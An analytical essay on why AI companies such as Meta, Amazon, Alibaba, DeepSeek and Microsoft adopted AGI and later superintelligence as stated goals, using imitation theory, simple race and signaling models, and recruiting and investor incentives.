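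The assignment was narrower than the title suggested. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, reports that Amazon set up the team after ChatGPT as it rushed to develop a competitive language model and improve Alexa. Any company behind in chatbots would have wanted those things, whether or not it believed in AGI.

Prasad himself seems to have taken the title seriously. He called AGI his "north star" in a 2024 TIME profile. His team had hired several leaders of the startup Adept that summer and licensed some of its technology, and was also hurrying to upgrade Alexa. Perhaps Prasad was pursuing AGI while Jassy was mainly paying for better products, much as Microsoft's executives had funded OpenAI's ambitions in 2019.

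Jassy used the term with some distance when he announced Prasad's departure and the December 2025 reorganisation, referring to "the team we've called 'AGI'" in a message quoted in CRN's *Amazon CEO Says New AI Leader Has 'Unified Focus'*. Amazon kept the name, and the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel took over frontier model research within the AGI organisation.

### Meta's two reasons

Meta is the best-documented case because Mark Zuckerberg explained why he wanted general intelligence and why he was announcing that goal. On January 18, 2024, he said in an Instagram video that the next generation of Meta's services required "full general intelligence". He said the best AI assistants for consumers, creators and businesses would need advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory. He also hoped to release the results as open source so that outsiders could use and modify them.

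On the same day, Zuckerberg gave The Verge a second reason, in an interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*. He repeated that Meta needed general intelligence to build the products it wanted, and said he was stating this publicly because many top researchers preferred to work on "the more ambitious problems". *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024) summarised this as Meta adopting the goal "largely to help attract the best engineers".

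That summary goes beyond what Zuckerberg said. He said Meta was building general intelligence for its products and announcing the goal to help it recruit. If he meant what he said, then without the need to recruit, Meta might have done much the same research but would have said less about its ultimate purpose. Recruitment would then explain why talk of general intelligence spread better than it explains the research.

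The two reasons are hard to separate, though, because Meta could not build the products without the researchers. Zuckerberg told The Verge that several companies were competing for the same people and that investors were making it easy for researchers to start their own companies. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, wrote that Google was reportedly giving some of its AI staff stock worth more than $1 million to stop them leaving for OpenAI. Kahn thought Zuckerberg had researchers in mind even when he listed how many Nvidia chips Meta would own, because researchers need these scarce chips for their experiments.

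Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI teams on the same day. Meta had founded its research division, FAIR, more than a decade earlier and had created a separate group for generative AI products in 2023. Kahn wrote that the two were merging, while The Verge wrote that FAIR was moving to the same part of the company as the product group. The Verge's description seems more accurate, since FAIR still existed under its own name in 2025. Either way, the purpose was to get research into products faster. Kahn compared the change to Google's merger nine months earlier, so Meta may have been copying a rival's structure as well as its goal.

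The announcement was a sharp change of tone for Meta. Jerome Pesenti, who was its vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble" that distracted people from concrete problems. Kahn interpreted Meta's new message to researchers as "We don't think it's technobabble anymore, please come and work for us". Meta's product teams had mostly wanted specialised AI for tasks such as tagging friends in photos, recommending posts and removing fake accounts.

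At Davos the same week, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, still maintained that researchers were "missing something really, really big" and were nowhere near human-level intelligence. According to Axios, he said he would be happy to build something as smart as a cat by the end of his career. This counts against the idea that Meta adopted the goal because its scientists had seen decisive evidence. But LeCun accepted that AGI might be possible eventually, and Zuckerberg could have drawn his own conclusions from the success of large language models.

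Zuckerberg told researchers that Meta was aiming at general intelligence because, by his account, they wanted an employer with that goal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already offered them this. ChatGPT probably also mattered a great deal to Meta, because it had shown that people wanted the kind of general-purpose assistants Zuckerberg had in mind. But a wish to compete with ChatGPT does not explain why he told researchers about the goal.

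### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Imitation does not fully explain the Chinese companies' statements. In spring 2023 the hedge fund High-Flyer announced an independent research group to explore the essence of AGI, which became DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 暗涌Waves that year that he was driven mainly by curiosity and that DeepSeek would concentrate on research rather than applications. High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced A100 chips before ChatGPT came out, so its interest in large-scale AI was not simply a reaction to the chatbot.

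In a second interview with 暗涌Waves, in July 2024, Liang said that OpenAI was not a god and could not always stay in front. He also complained that Chinese companies had grown used to making money from other people's innovations, and he wanted DeepSeek to contribute to the frontier instead. Liang therefore measured DeepSeek against OpenAI, and perhaps drew inspiration from it, but he didn't argue that DeepSeek had to pursue AGI because OpenAI was pursuing it. He expected AGI within his lifetime and considered it a worthwhile problem for its own sake.

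Alibaba adopted the goal much later. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced it on February 20, 2025, a month after a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, released R1, a reasoning model that drew worldwide attention. Wu argued that AGI could take over or transform work that accounts for a large share of the world's output, so the industry built around it might become the largest in the world. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and would profit from demand for it even if another company built AGI first.

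Seven months later, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, Wu said that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He linked this goal to Alibaba's plans to offer Qwen as a kind of operating system for AI and to build more data centers.

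Wu justified both statements by citing the size of the opportunity and the demand for computing, not the danger of an American lab reaching the goal first. This weakens the evidence for direct imitation, although by September 2025 both OpenAI and Meta had already shifted their stated goals from AGI to superintelligence.

### A higher target

OpenAI had discussed superintelligence for years, often as a danger. In July 2023, a week before Musk launched xAI, OpenAI announced a team to work on keeping such systems under human control. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead that team, left OpenAI in 2024 and that June co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a startup that said safe superintelligence was its only goal and product.

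Altman made superintelligence an explicit aim of OpenAI in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*. He wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" as the company had traditionally understood it, and that OpenAI was therefore "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". He argued that superintelligent tools could greatly speed up scientific discovery and so make the world more prosperous. He presented the change as a response to technical progress and did not cite any competitor as a reason.

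Zuckerberg followed within six months. On June 30, 2025, he told Meta's staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and gathered the company's AI teams, including FAIR, into Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang in charge, shortly after Meta bought nearly half of Wang's data company, Scale AI. Fortune reported that by December, dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had left for Meta's new labs or Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Meta was also offering some recruits very large pay packages, so it is unclear from these moves how much the new goal itself attracted them.

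In a public letter that July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own aims, whereas others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He did not name those others, but Meta had clearly been paying attention to its competitors' stated goals, since he explained how its superintelligence would differ from theirs. The letter is some of the best evidence that one company's stated goals influence another's.

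Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in OpenAI's GPT-4, as Axios recalled, but the company's agreement with OpenAI kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. On October 28, 2025, the two companies announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it, limits on computing power would still apply, though these were well above the size of the leading models at the time. An independent panel of experts would also have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

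Nine days later, on November 6, Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team. He could hardly have done so while the old restrictions applied, so the timing is weak evidence of whether Microsoft was responding to Altman or Zuckerberg. His wording is stronger evidence. The contract had been about AGI, but he named superintelligence, as Meta had done that summer. Although he rejected the idea of a race, he was using the vocabulary of the companies most often said to be in one. He spent much of his essay explaining how Microsoft's "humanist" superintelligence differed from the usual kind.

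Superintelligence spread as a goal much faster than AGI had. OpenAI adopted AGI as its mission in 2015, and the largest technology companies took more than seven years to begin adopting it too. After Altman's post in January 2025, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft all named superintelligence as a goal within ten months. No single product launch explains this speed well, but it fits the idea that companies watch one another's declarations and that a goal stops setting an employer apart once all its competitors share it.

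Technical progress is also a good explanation. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 soon showed that other labs could build something similar. Executives at several companies could have looked at these models and independently decided that AGI was no longer ambitious enough. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people defined it in so many ways. The rise of the target may therefore reflect a combination of technical progress, competition for attention and the declining usefulness of the term "AGI".

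The table lists the main declarations in order of date. In the last column, "words", "organisation" and "spending" are the levels of adoption.

| Date | Company and target | Main reason given | Level of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | DeepSeek: AGI | Curiosity and the difficulty of the problem | Words and organisation: a new research company |
| April 2023 | Google: "general AI" | Faster progress and better products | Words and organisation: merger of DeepMind and Brain |
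| Mid-2023 | Amazon: AGI in a job title | Catching up in language models and improving Alexa | Organisation: a team reporting to the chief executive |
| July 2023 | xAI: "a good AGI" | AGI was coming anyway and no one company should dominate it | Words and organisation: a new company |
| January 2024 | Meta: general intelligence | Better assistants; attracting ambitious researchers | Words, organisation and spending: FAIR moved next to the product team, large chip purchases |
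| January 2025 | OpenAI: superintelligence | Confidence that it knew how to build AGI | Words |
| February 2025 | Alibaba: AGI | Size of the future market | Words and spending: a three-year plan for cloud and AI |
| June 2025 | Meta: superintelligence | Faster progress; later, "personal" use by everyone | Words, organisation and spending: Superintelligence Labs, stake in Scale AI |
| September 2025 | Alibaba: superintelligence | AGI was only a starting point; demand for computing | Words and spending: expansion of the three-year plan |
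| November 2025 | Microsoft: superintelligence | Useful systems in fields such as medicine | Words and organisation: a new team |

Only xAI said it started mainly because of how other AGI developers were behaving. Google, Amazon and Meta talked mostly about products or catching up, while DeepSeek and OpenAI talked mostly about the technology and the problem itself. Taken at face value, these reasons support the product and common-cause explanations more often than they support imitation. But Zuckerberg's comments on recruitment and Brin's memo to his staff show that a rival's goal could matter even at companies whose official announcements did not mention it.

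### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In September 2026 some executives began to say that the original goal had been reached. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Fried reported that when Greg Brockman was asked whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model", and that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

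Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less cautious. By September 8 he had declared in a post on X that AGI had arrived, pointing to Astra and the Nvidia hardware OpenAI had used to train it, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that another 400,000 of the chips were on their way. Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

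Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, and no independent body had confirmed it. Brockman referred to a US government review of the model, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review was voluntary and did not amount to official clearance. Astra could work directly inside professional software, from circuit design to tax returns, and it had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These abilities did not by themselves establish that it met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

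When a lab announces that it has reached AGI, its rivals can make the same claim for their own models, dispute the definition, or say that the real goal was always something higher. The turn to superintelligence in 2025 had already made the last option easy, and it meant that OpenAI could say it had reached AGI without having to find a new purpose. By then, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more worried about going too fast. He wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

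The word "superintelligence" also soon began to lose its meaning. On September 23, Siegler (2026) joked in *The Great AI Agent Race • A "Super" AI Rebrand Attempt* that everyone would clearly adopt "Super Intelligence" as the new branding for AI. Six days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order left the legal definition of artificial intelligence unchanged and applied the new name to everything that definition covers, including spam filters.

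## Why would a company match a rival's goal and not only its products?

A company can respond to a rival's products without adopting its goal, as Microsoft did when it invested in OpenAI in 2019. Matching the goal makes sense only if it gets the company something that copying the products would not. It might protect the company from a rival that reaches AGI first, or help it hire researchers or raise money. It might also be a sensible response to learning that a well-informed rival thinks AGI is possible.

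### Rivalry and information

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm copies others because it thinks they know something it doesn't. In rivalry-based theories, it copies them to keep up with them or to limit competition.

The two researchers had already tried to tell these motives apart in the Japanese soft-drink industry, which launched about 980 new products a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A cooking-oil maker introduced a honey drink in 1985, and it caught on slowly. Suntory, a big drinks company, launched its own version in 1986, and many firms followed. In 1989 alone, 28 firms introduced honey drinks.

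Firms looking for information should follow larger companies, whose choices seem better informed, while firms worried about rivals should follow companies like themselves. In *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, Asaba and Lieberman (1999) found both patterns among drink makers, which followed larger competitors into new kinds of drink but often copied firms with similar resources within established categories.

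AGI was more like a brand-new drink than an established one, so this study would suggest that companies adopted the goal because they took a rival's choice as informative. But OpenAI was far smaller than Google, Amazon or Meta when they reorganised their AI teams after ChatGPT. If they took its choices as informative, it was for its expertise, not its size. The spread of superintelligence as a goal in 2025 looks more like rivalry, since Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft were large companies with similar resources. However, there are too few AI companies to repeat the soft-drink test properly, and firms can also behave alike because they are responding to the same event.

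In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as they try to change. They described coercive pressure from governments and others that an organisation depends on, mimetic pressure to copy others under uncertainty, and normative pressure from professions whose members share training and ideas. They linked copying to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, and AGI involves both. But Beckert points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) that they did not mean that pressure to converge is more important than pressure to diverge. Their theory makes it less surprising that AI companies share a vague goal, but it does not imply that they all must.

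### Fear of being second

A simple game, with numbers invented for illustration, can show when fear of a rival would be enough to make a company pursue AGI. Suppose that pursuing AGI costs C, that the winner gets a prize V, and that someone wins with probability p. If a rival wins, the company loses L, perhaps because its existing business collapses. A company with no rival pursues AGI if the expected prize exceeds the cost, or pV > C.

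Now suppose that a rival is already pursuing AGI. If the company joins, the two split the same overall chance of success, and each wins with probability p/2. Staying out gives the company an expected loss of pL. Joining gives it (p/2)V − (p/2)L − C. Joining is therefore better when

(p/2)(V + L) > C.

The rival's entry makes the company more eager to pursue AGI only if (p/2)(V + L) > pV, which simplifies to L > V, that is, if the company would lose more from the rival's victory than it would gain from its own.

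Let p be 0.2, V be 100 and C be 25. Without a rival, the expected prize is 20, which is less than C, so the company stays out. With a rival and a loss L of 200, the left side of the condition is 30, so the company joins. If L is only 50, the left side is 15 and the company stays out. The rival has discouraged it here, because sharing the chance of winning lowers the value of joining by more than the fear of losing raises it. With a rival, the company joins only when L exceeds 150.

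The table gives the company's expected payoff when L is 200.

| | Rival stays out | Rival pursues AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stays out** | 0 | −40 |
| **Company pursues AGI** | −5 | −35 |

If the rival has the same payoffs, both companies do best by staying out, and neither has a reason to enter as long as it expects the other to stay out. But once one enters, the other loses 35 if it follows and 40 if it stays out, so it follows. Both can then end up pursuing AGI even though each expects to lose money.

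The first company to pursue AGI need not be motivated by profit. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI when they had almost nothing to sell, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. A few people who want AGI for its own sake could draw in companies that would not otherwise have pursued it. In the game, though, a company responds to its rival's pursuit of AGI, so an announcement matters only if it changes what the company believes the rival is doing.

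Fear also becomes a weaker motive as more companies compete. If a third company would split the same 0.2 chance with two others, joining is worth (0.2/3)(100 + 200) = 20 to it, which is less than the cost of 25, so it stays out. A sixth company would join only if L were above 650. This kind of fear therefore explains a pair of rivals better than the larger group that had formed by 2025, unless the latecomers thought they had much more to lose.

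The game also assumes that joining lowers the rival's chance of winning. Suppose instead that each company wins with probability p whatever the other does. The company's expected loss from the rival is then the same whether it joins or not, so the condition for joining returns to pV > C. Fear of a rival's success gives a company a reason to imitate the rival only if imitation would make that success less likely.

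Real companies are probably somewhere between these two cases. Hiring a rival's best researchers or buying scarce chips it needed might slow the rival down, but training another model in a separate data center might do nothing to stop it.

### Preemption when everyone shares the catastrophe

The game so far leaves out the possibility that AGI itself causes a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a model that first appeared in December 2025 to argue that even a large danger of disaster would not make competitors hold back. Preemption means investing or acting earlier than one otherwise would, to avoid being second.

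Economists have long known that competition can either speed up or delay a company's investment. When a project is costly, irreversible and uncertain, a company can gain by waiting to learn more, but the fear of losing the prize to a rival pushes it to move sooner. Tan cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which rivals may all delay, like marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

Tan's players are two identical countries, with the United States and China in mind, that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. AGI is worth V if it is safe, and the country that comes second gets a share S of that value. The chance that AGI is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each country suffers a loss D, no matter which one deployed it. The expected payoffs are

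- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a country compares leading with following, the term cancels, and leading is better once

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D does not appear in this threshold, so a worse catastrophe does not delay the race. But D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile, because the leader comes out ahead only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). When V is between the two thresholds, countries deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

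Suppose, for illustration, that I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.5, and the country in second place gets nothing. A country does better by leading than by following if AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying AGI is worthwhile only if it is worth more than 120. If AGI is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each country would rather lead. Doubling D to 200 raises the threshold for deploying to 220 but leaves the threshold for leading at 20.

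Worry about safety can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Tan adds a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between a country's own chance of making AGI safe and its rival's. In the example, a country that puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 45% would want to lead if AGI were worth at least 10, instead of 20. If it thought the gap was more than ten percentage points, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. So a limited disaster that made both sides more worried about AGI could make them hurry.

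Tan gives Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who have justified joining or speeding up the race by saying they would be more careful than others. Altman made much the same argument in 2015, when he said someone other than Google should build AGI first. This argument gives a company a reason to match a rival's goal of building AGI, since it can't make AGI safer than the rival would just by selling a similar chatbot.

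The model's weak point is Tan's assumption that if one country holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The danger is then the same either way, so it doesn't affect the country's choice. If holding back meant that neither country deployed yet, safety research would continue, and the danger would again be a reason to wait. Tan accepts something close to this, writing that a country could go back to weighing the risks if it had reliable evidence that its rival was far behind.

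A December 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, considers an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race. According to Tan, it finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) summarises the report more gloomily, as showing that incentives favour acceleration until the parties can coordinate. The two accounts are compatible, because countries that prefer restraint may still race if they don't expect restraint from each other.

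The other crucial assumption is S, the share that goes to whoever comes second. Tan sets it near zero, arguing that the first country with AGI would dominate the other militarily and economically. In the example, raising S to 0.4 raises the value of AGI at which countries start to race from 20 to 100. At 0.5, being first has no advantage, so the pressure to preempt disappears. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until AGI was worth 220. For the countries to wait that long, S would have to be about 0.45.

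Unlike Tan's countries, a company that comes second does not lose its sovereignty, and it may be able to license the winner's technology or sell computing power to the winner. Second place clearly had a value above zero for Microsoft, which funded OpenAI partly to bring business to its cloud. The model also explains when someone already in the race would deploy, a decision that comes after the decision to enter.

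### Would the first company keep its lead?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the jury in Musk's case against OpenAI in May 2026 that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage". He expected that company's lead to keep growing, and said the resulting "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

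Musk's lawyers called Russell as an expert and paid him $5,000 an hour. But he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development and had long argued for tighter oversight of AI labs, so he probably did not form his views for the trial. His testimony is good evidence that a leading researcher holds the winner-take-all belief, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, because nobody has yet seen what happens after a company builds a system that everyone accepts as AGI.

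In business, imitators usually catch up. *Article Review*, an anonymous summary of Lieberman and Asaba's 2006 paper, quotes them as saying that first-mover advantages rarely "prevent entry by imitative followers". Close competition can also keep changing which firm leads. In the simple formal model in Fang and Denrell's *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (2021), firms with similar starting levels take turns in the lead. This gives them more varied practices to copy, so they progress further than if one firm had started far ahead. The model is not about AI, and it assumes that firms can learn from whoever is leading, which believers in a decisive lead doubt.

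AI's history so far fits the pattern of imitation fairly well. According to Hassabis, the leading labs had similar language models when ChatGPT came out. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and even Microsoft copied BERT in about six months.

People who expect a decisive lead can answer that AGI would be different because it could do AI research. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and AGI makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the follower has AGI, the leader has done work that would have taken 40 months at the old speed, which could make its AI far more capable. But if the follower's research then speeds up tenfold too, it can do the same work in four months, so it is still four months behind. For the lead to become permanent, research would have to keep accelerating in a way that widens the gap, or the leader would have to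 use its temporary advantage to take the customers, chips or political power that the follower needs.

The winner-take-all argument therefore depends on whether followers can copy a leader faster than the leader can secure its position. If copying takes six months and securing the lead takes five years, a company can let its rivals pay for the early research and follow later. But if securing the lead takes only three months, a company that waits for a finished product to copy will be too late. That risk is the best reason to match a rival's goal before the rival has anything to sell.

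Even a company that plans to follow its rivals has to prepare, as Microsoft learned from BERT. To copy AGI quickly, it may need much the same researchers and data centers as a company that wants to build AGI first, so its spending might look the same as if it had adopted the goal.

The belief can cause a race whether or not it is true, since L in the entry game is what the company thinks it would lose. OpenAI's founders clearly put L very high when they wrote of preventing an "AGI dictatorship". Russell has also said that Hassabis told him of very similar concerns. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI says when it* reports that, in a December 2025 deposition, Russell recalled Hassabis describing "a race that they couldn't pull out of". This second-hand account shows that Hassabis felt trapped by competition more than it shows that he expected a single permanent winner.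 Microsoft's executives, who turned OpenAI down in 2017, seem to have put L much lower.

### What a rival's confidence is worth

A company may also follow a rival because the rival seems better informed. In the entry game, suppose again that the loss is only 50, so fear alone would not make the company join. If the company concludes from the rival's declaration that the chance of reaching AGI is 0.4 rather than 0.2, the left side of the condition becomes 0.2 × 150, or 30, and the company joins.

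The company changed its mind because of what it inferred from the rival's declaration, not out of fear. At p = 0.4, it would expect a prize of 40 without a rival, so it would pursue AGI even more eagerly if the rival disappeared. A company that had joined out of fear would lose its reason to continue. Two companies can therefore respond to a declaration in the same way but react in opposite ways if the company that made it gives up.

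Companies can go badly wrong when they learn mainly from each other's decisions. Asaba and Lieberman describe information cascades, in which firms come to ignore their own information and copy what other firms do. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be achievable or not, and each company's private research has a two-thirds chance of getting the right answer. Two companies find encouraging evidence and adopt the goal. The third finds discouraging evidence, but it can infer that the first two found encouraging evidence. Two encouraging results outweigh one discouraging result, so it adopts the goal too. Every later company does the same, even if its own evidence is discouraging.

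If AGI were a dead end, there would be a one-in-nine chance that the first two companies were both misled in this way. A long list of adopters would then look like strong evidence, even though it reflected only two companies' information. Real labs see more than each other's decisions because they read the same papers and can test rival models, so a mistaken cascade should be less likely.

Meta's 2024 decision to pursue AGI resembles a cascade in some ways, since Zuckerberg announced the goal despite Yann LeCun's doubts. The confidence of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have outweighed those doubts. But Zuckerberg did not say so, and his product and hiring reasons would have led to the same announcement.

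Managers may also follow rivals to protect themselves. Asaba and Lieberman mention the common observation that companies seldom fire managers for making the same mistake as their rivals, but blame them heavily for being wrong when the rivals are right. An executive who privately thought AGI was unlikely might still think it safer to pursue it, because being wrong alone could hurt the executive badly even if the company would recover easily.

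*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) suggests that a company can infer something from a declaration alone, but only roughly. In the paper's model, an informed sender advises someone with slightly different interests. The message itself doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note in describing the model. The sender can still reveal a range that contains the truth, but not the exact truth.

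"Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) includes an example that can be adapted to AGI. Suppose a lab privately rates the prospects of AGI from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants outsiders to act as though the rating were 0.1 higher than it is. Outsiders would not believe an exact number, because if they did, the lab would always exaggerate it. The most the lab can credibly tell them is whether its rating is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). If they hear "high", they should assume a rating of about 0.65, the middle of that range. If the lab wanted to raise outsiders' estimate by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from what it said.

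Labs have strong reasons to exaggerate to investors and recruits, so competitors should probably discount their announcements heavily. Labs also have some reason to sound less confident, because a lab that convinces everyone that AGI is near may attract more rivals. But competitors should mainly look at what a lab does. They can learn more from a large training run than from a mission statement, and more still from a working model they can test. The more a competitor relies on such evidence, the more the inference explanation resembles the product and common-cause explanations, because the declared goal itself has little influence.

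### Recruiting researchers

A company needs researchers to build better products. If the ones it wants would prefer to work on AGI, it has to offer them that goal, pay them more to work on something else, or do without them. Zuckerberg gave this as the reason for making Meta's goal public. The need to recruit can lead a company to match a rival's goal even if it does not fear the rival's success or trust the rival's judgment.

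In the entry game, naming AGI as its goal would lower the company's cost, C. If easier hiring cut that cost from 25 to 18, the company would pursue AGI even without a rival, since the expected prize is 20. Rivals matter because they give researchers somewhere else to go. A company can hire ambitious people for narrower projects while nobody offers work on AGI, but those projects become harder to staff once OpenAI and DeepMind do.

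Researchers have difficulty telling which companies are sincere about the goal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analysed the same problem for employers, who know less about applicants' abilities than the applicants do. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y but the more productive ones only y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier.

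Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching. At 1.5, for example, the education costs them 0.75 and costs the others 1.5, for the same raise of 1. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if education teaches nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

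Spence noted that applicants are also poorly informed about employers, but he set that problem aside. His condition for an informative signal applies to employers too. A half-hearted company can say "we are building AGI" as easily as a committed one, so the statement alone should not convince a researcher. Large purchases of chips are better evidence of commitment, although Meta could also use its chips to recommend posts and sell advertising.

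A company can show more commitment by doing things it would regret if it were not serious. It might reserve computing power for research with no planned product, or turn down revenue that would distract its researchers. DeepSeek's reported decision to put AGI research ahead of consumer traffic is a signal of this kind, if the company sticks to it.

Reputation can also make a company's stated goal somewhat more credible. Spence built his model for job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Large AI companies hire constantly, and their researchers talk to each other and can leave. If a company promised work on AGI and then assigned its new staff to advertising, it would probably have more trouble hiring later.

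Declaring an AGI goal becomes less useful for recruiting once every company does it. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which every type of sender sends the same signal. If serious and unserious companies all claim to be building AGI, the claim doesn't help researchers tell them apart. But a company may still be afraid to drop the claim, because researchers might conclude that it has given up. Companies could therefore keep claiming the goal long after it has stopped giving any of them an advantage. They also have a reason to look for something that still sets them apart, such as a higher target or an unusually large computing budget.

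Hiring can also spread the goal without any declaration, as it did at xAI. This is what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure, in which people bring the outlook of their profession with them.

### Persuading investors

The goal of AGI also gives investors a reason to fund a company whose products could not justify the money. If investors think a company has a 1% chance of capturing $10 trillion in value, that chance alone is worth $100 billion, before discounting for delay and risk. The sales of a young company with a single chatbot could not justify a valuation near that. A rival that promises only a better chatbot may struggle to raise as much, even if its current chatbot is just as good.

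According to *Article Review*, Lieberman and Asaba suggest that smaller companies can look legitimate by copying more prestigious ones, and that this helped small internet companies raise money during the boom of the late 1990s. A new AI lab could benefit in the same way from adopting a famous lab's goal, since investors can compare it with a lab they already know.

Investors, like researchers, have to judge whether a company means what it says. Announcing an AGI goal is easy, so it should sway them less as more companies do it. Investors also want different things. Microsoft's finance chief, for example, was counting more on Azure revenue than on AGI. The goal's appeal to investors probably matters most for startups such as xAI, which had no products when it launched. Google, Amazon and Meta could fund a lot of research from their existing businesses, although they still had to convince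 shareholders that they were not falling behind.

A goal that starts as a way to stand out can become one that investors expect. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described this process in *Promising Technology* (1993). Engineers promise that a technology will be able to do something, and funders and managers put the promise on their agendas. People then treat it as a requirement, and anyone working in the field has to show progress toward it or explain why not. Nobody needs to believe the promise very strongly, as long as each participant thinks the others will act on it.

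Something like this seems to have happened with AGI. In 2015, OpenAI's founders had to explain why they were trying to build it. By January 2024, Axios was remarking on Apple's absence from the effort to build it.

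## Would the rivals have chosen AGI anyway?

A company can have good reasons to copy a rival's goal without having copied it. The best available evidence of whether companies copied the goal is when they adopted it, and what happened to companies that saw the same research and faced the same competitors but rejected it.

### The case for the technology

Before large language models, an AI system usually did one job. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), lists landmark systems from the 1950s Perceptron to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and notes that each had a particular purpose. A language model also trains on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.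 In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

The 2020 paper on scaling laws, which several of Anthropic's founders helped write, gave labs a reason to expect more from larger models. It found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has about 84% of the error, as long as data and computing power also increase enough. The gain is small but was regular enough for labs to plan around. Later that year, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. A lab with these results could have decided, without reading OpenAI's charter, that one system might eventually do most mental work.

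Opinion changed as the evidence came in. Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who used to work at DeepMind, said that saying AGI was on the horizon was "almost blasphemous" in 2020 but seemed "increasingly consensus" by 2025, according to The Guardian's *‘It’s missing something’* (2025).

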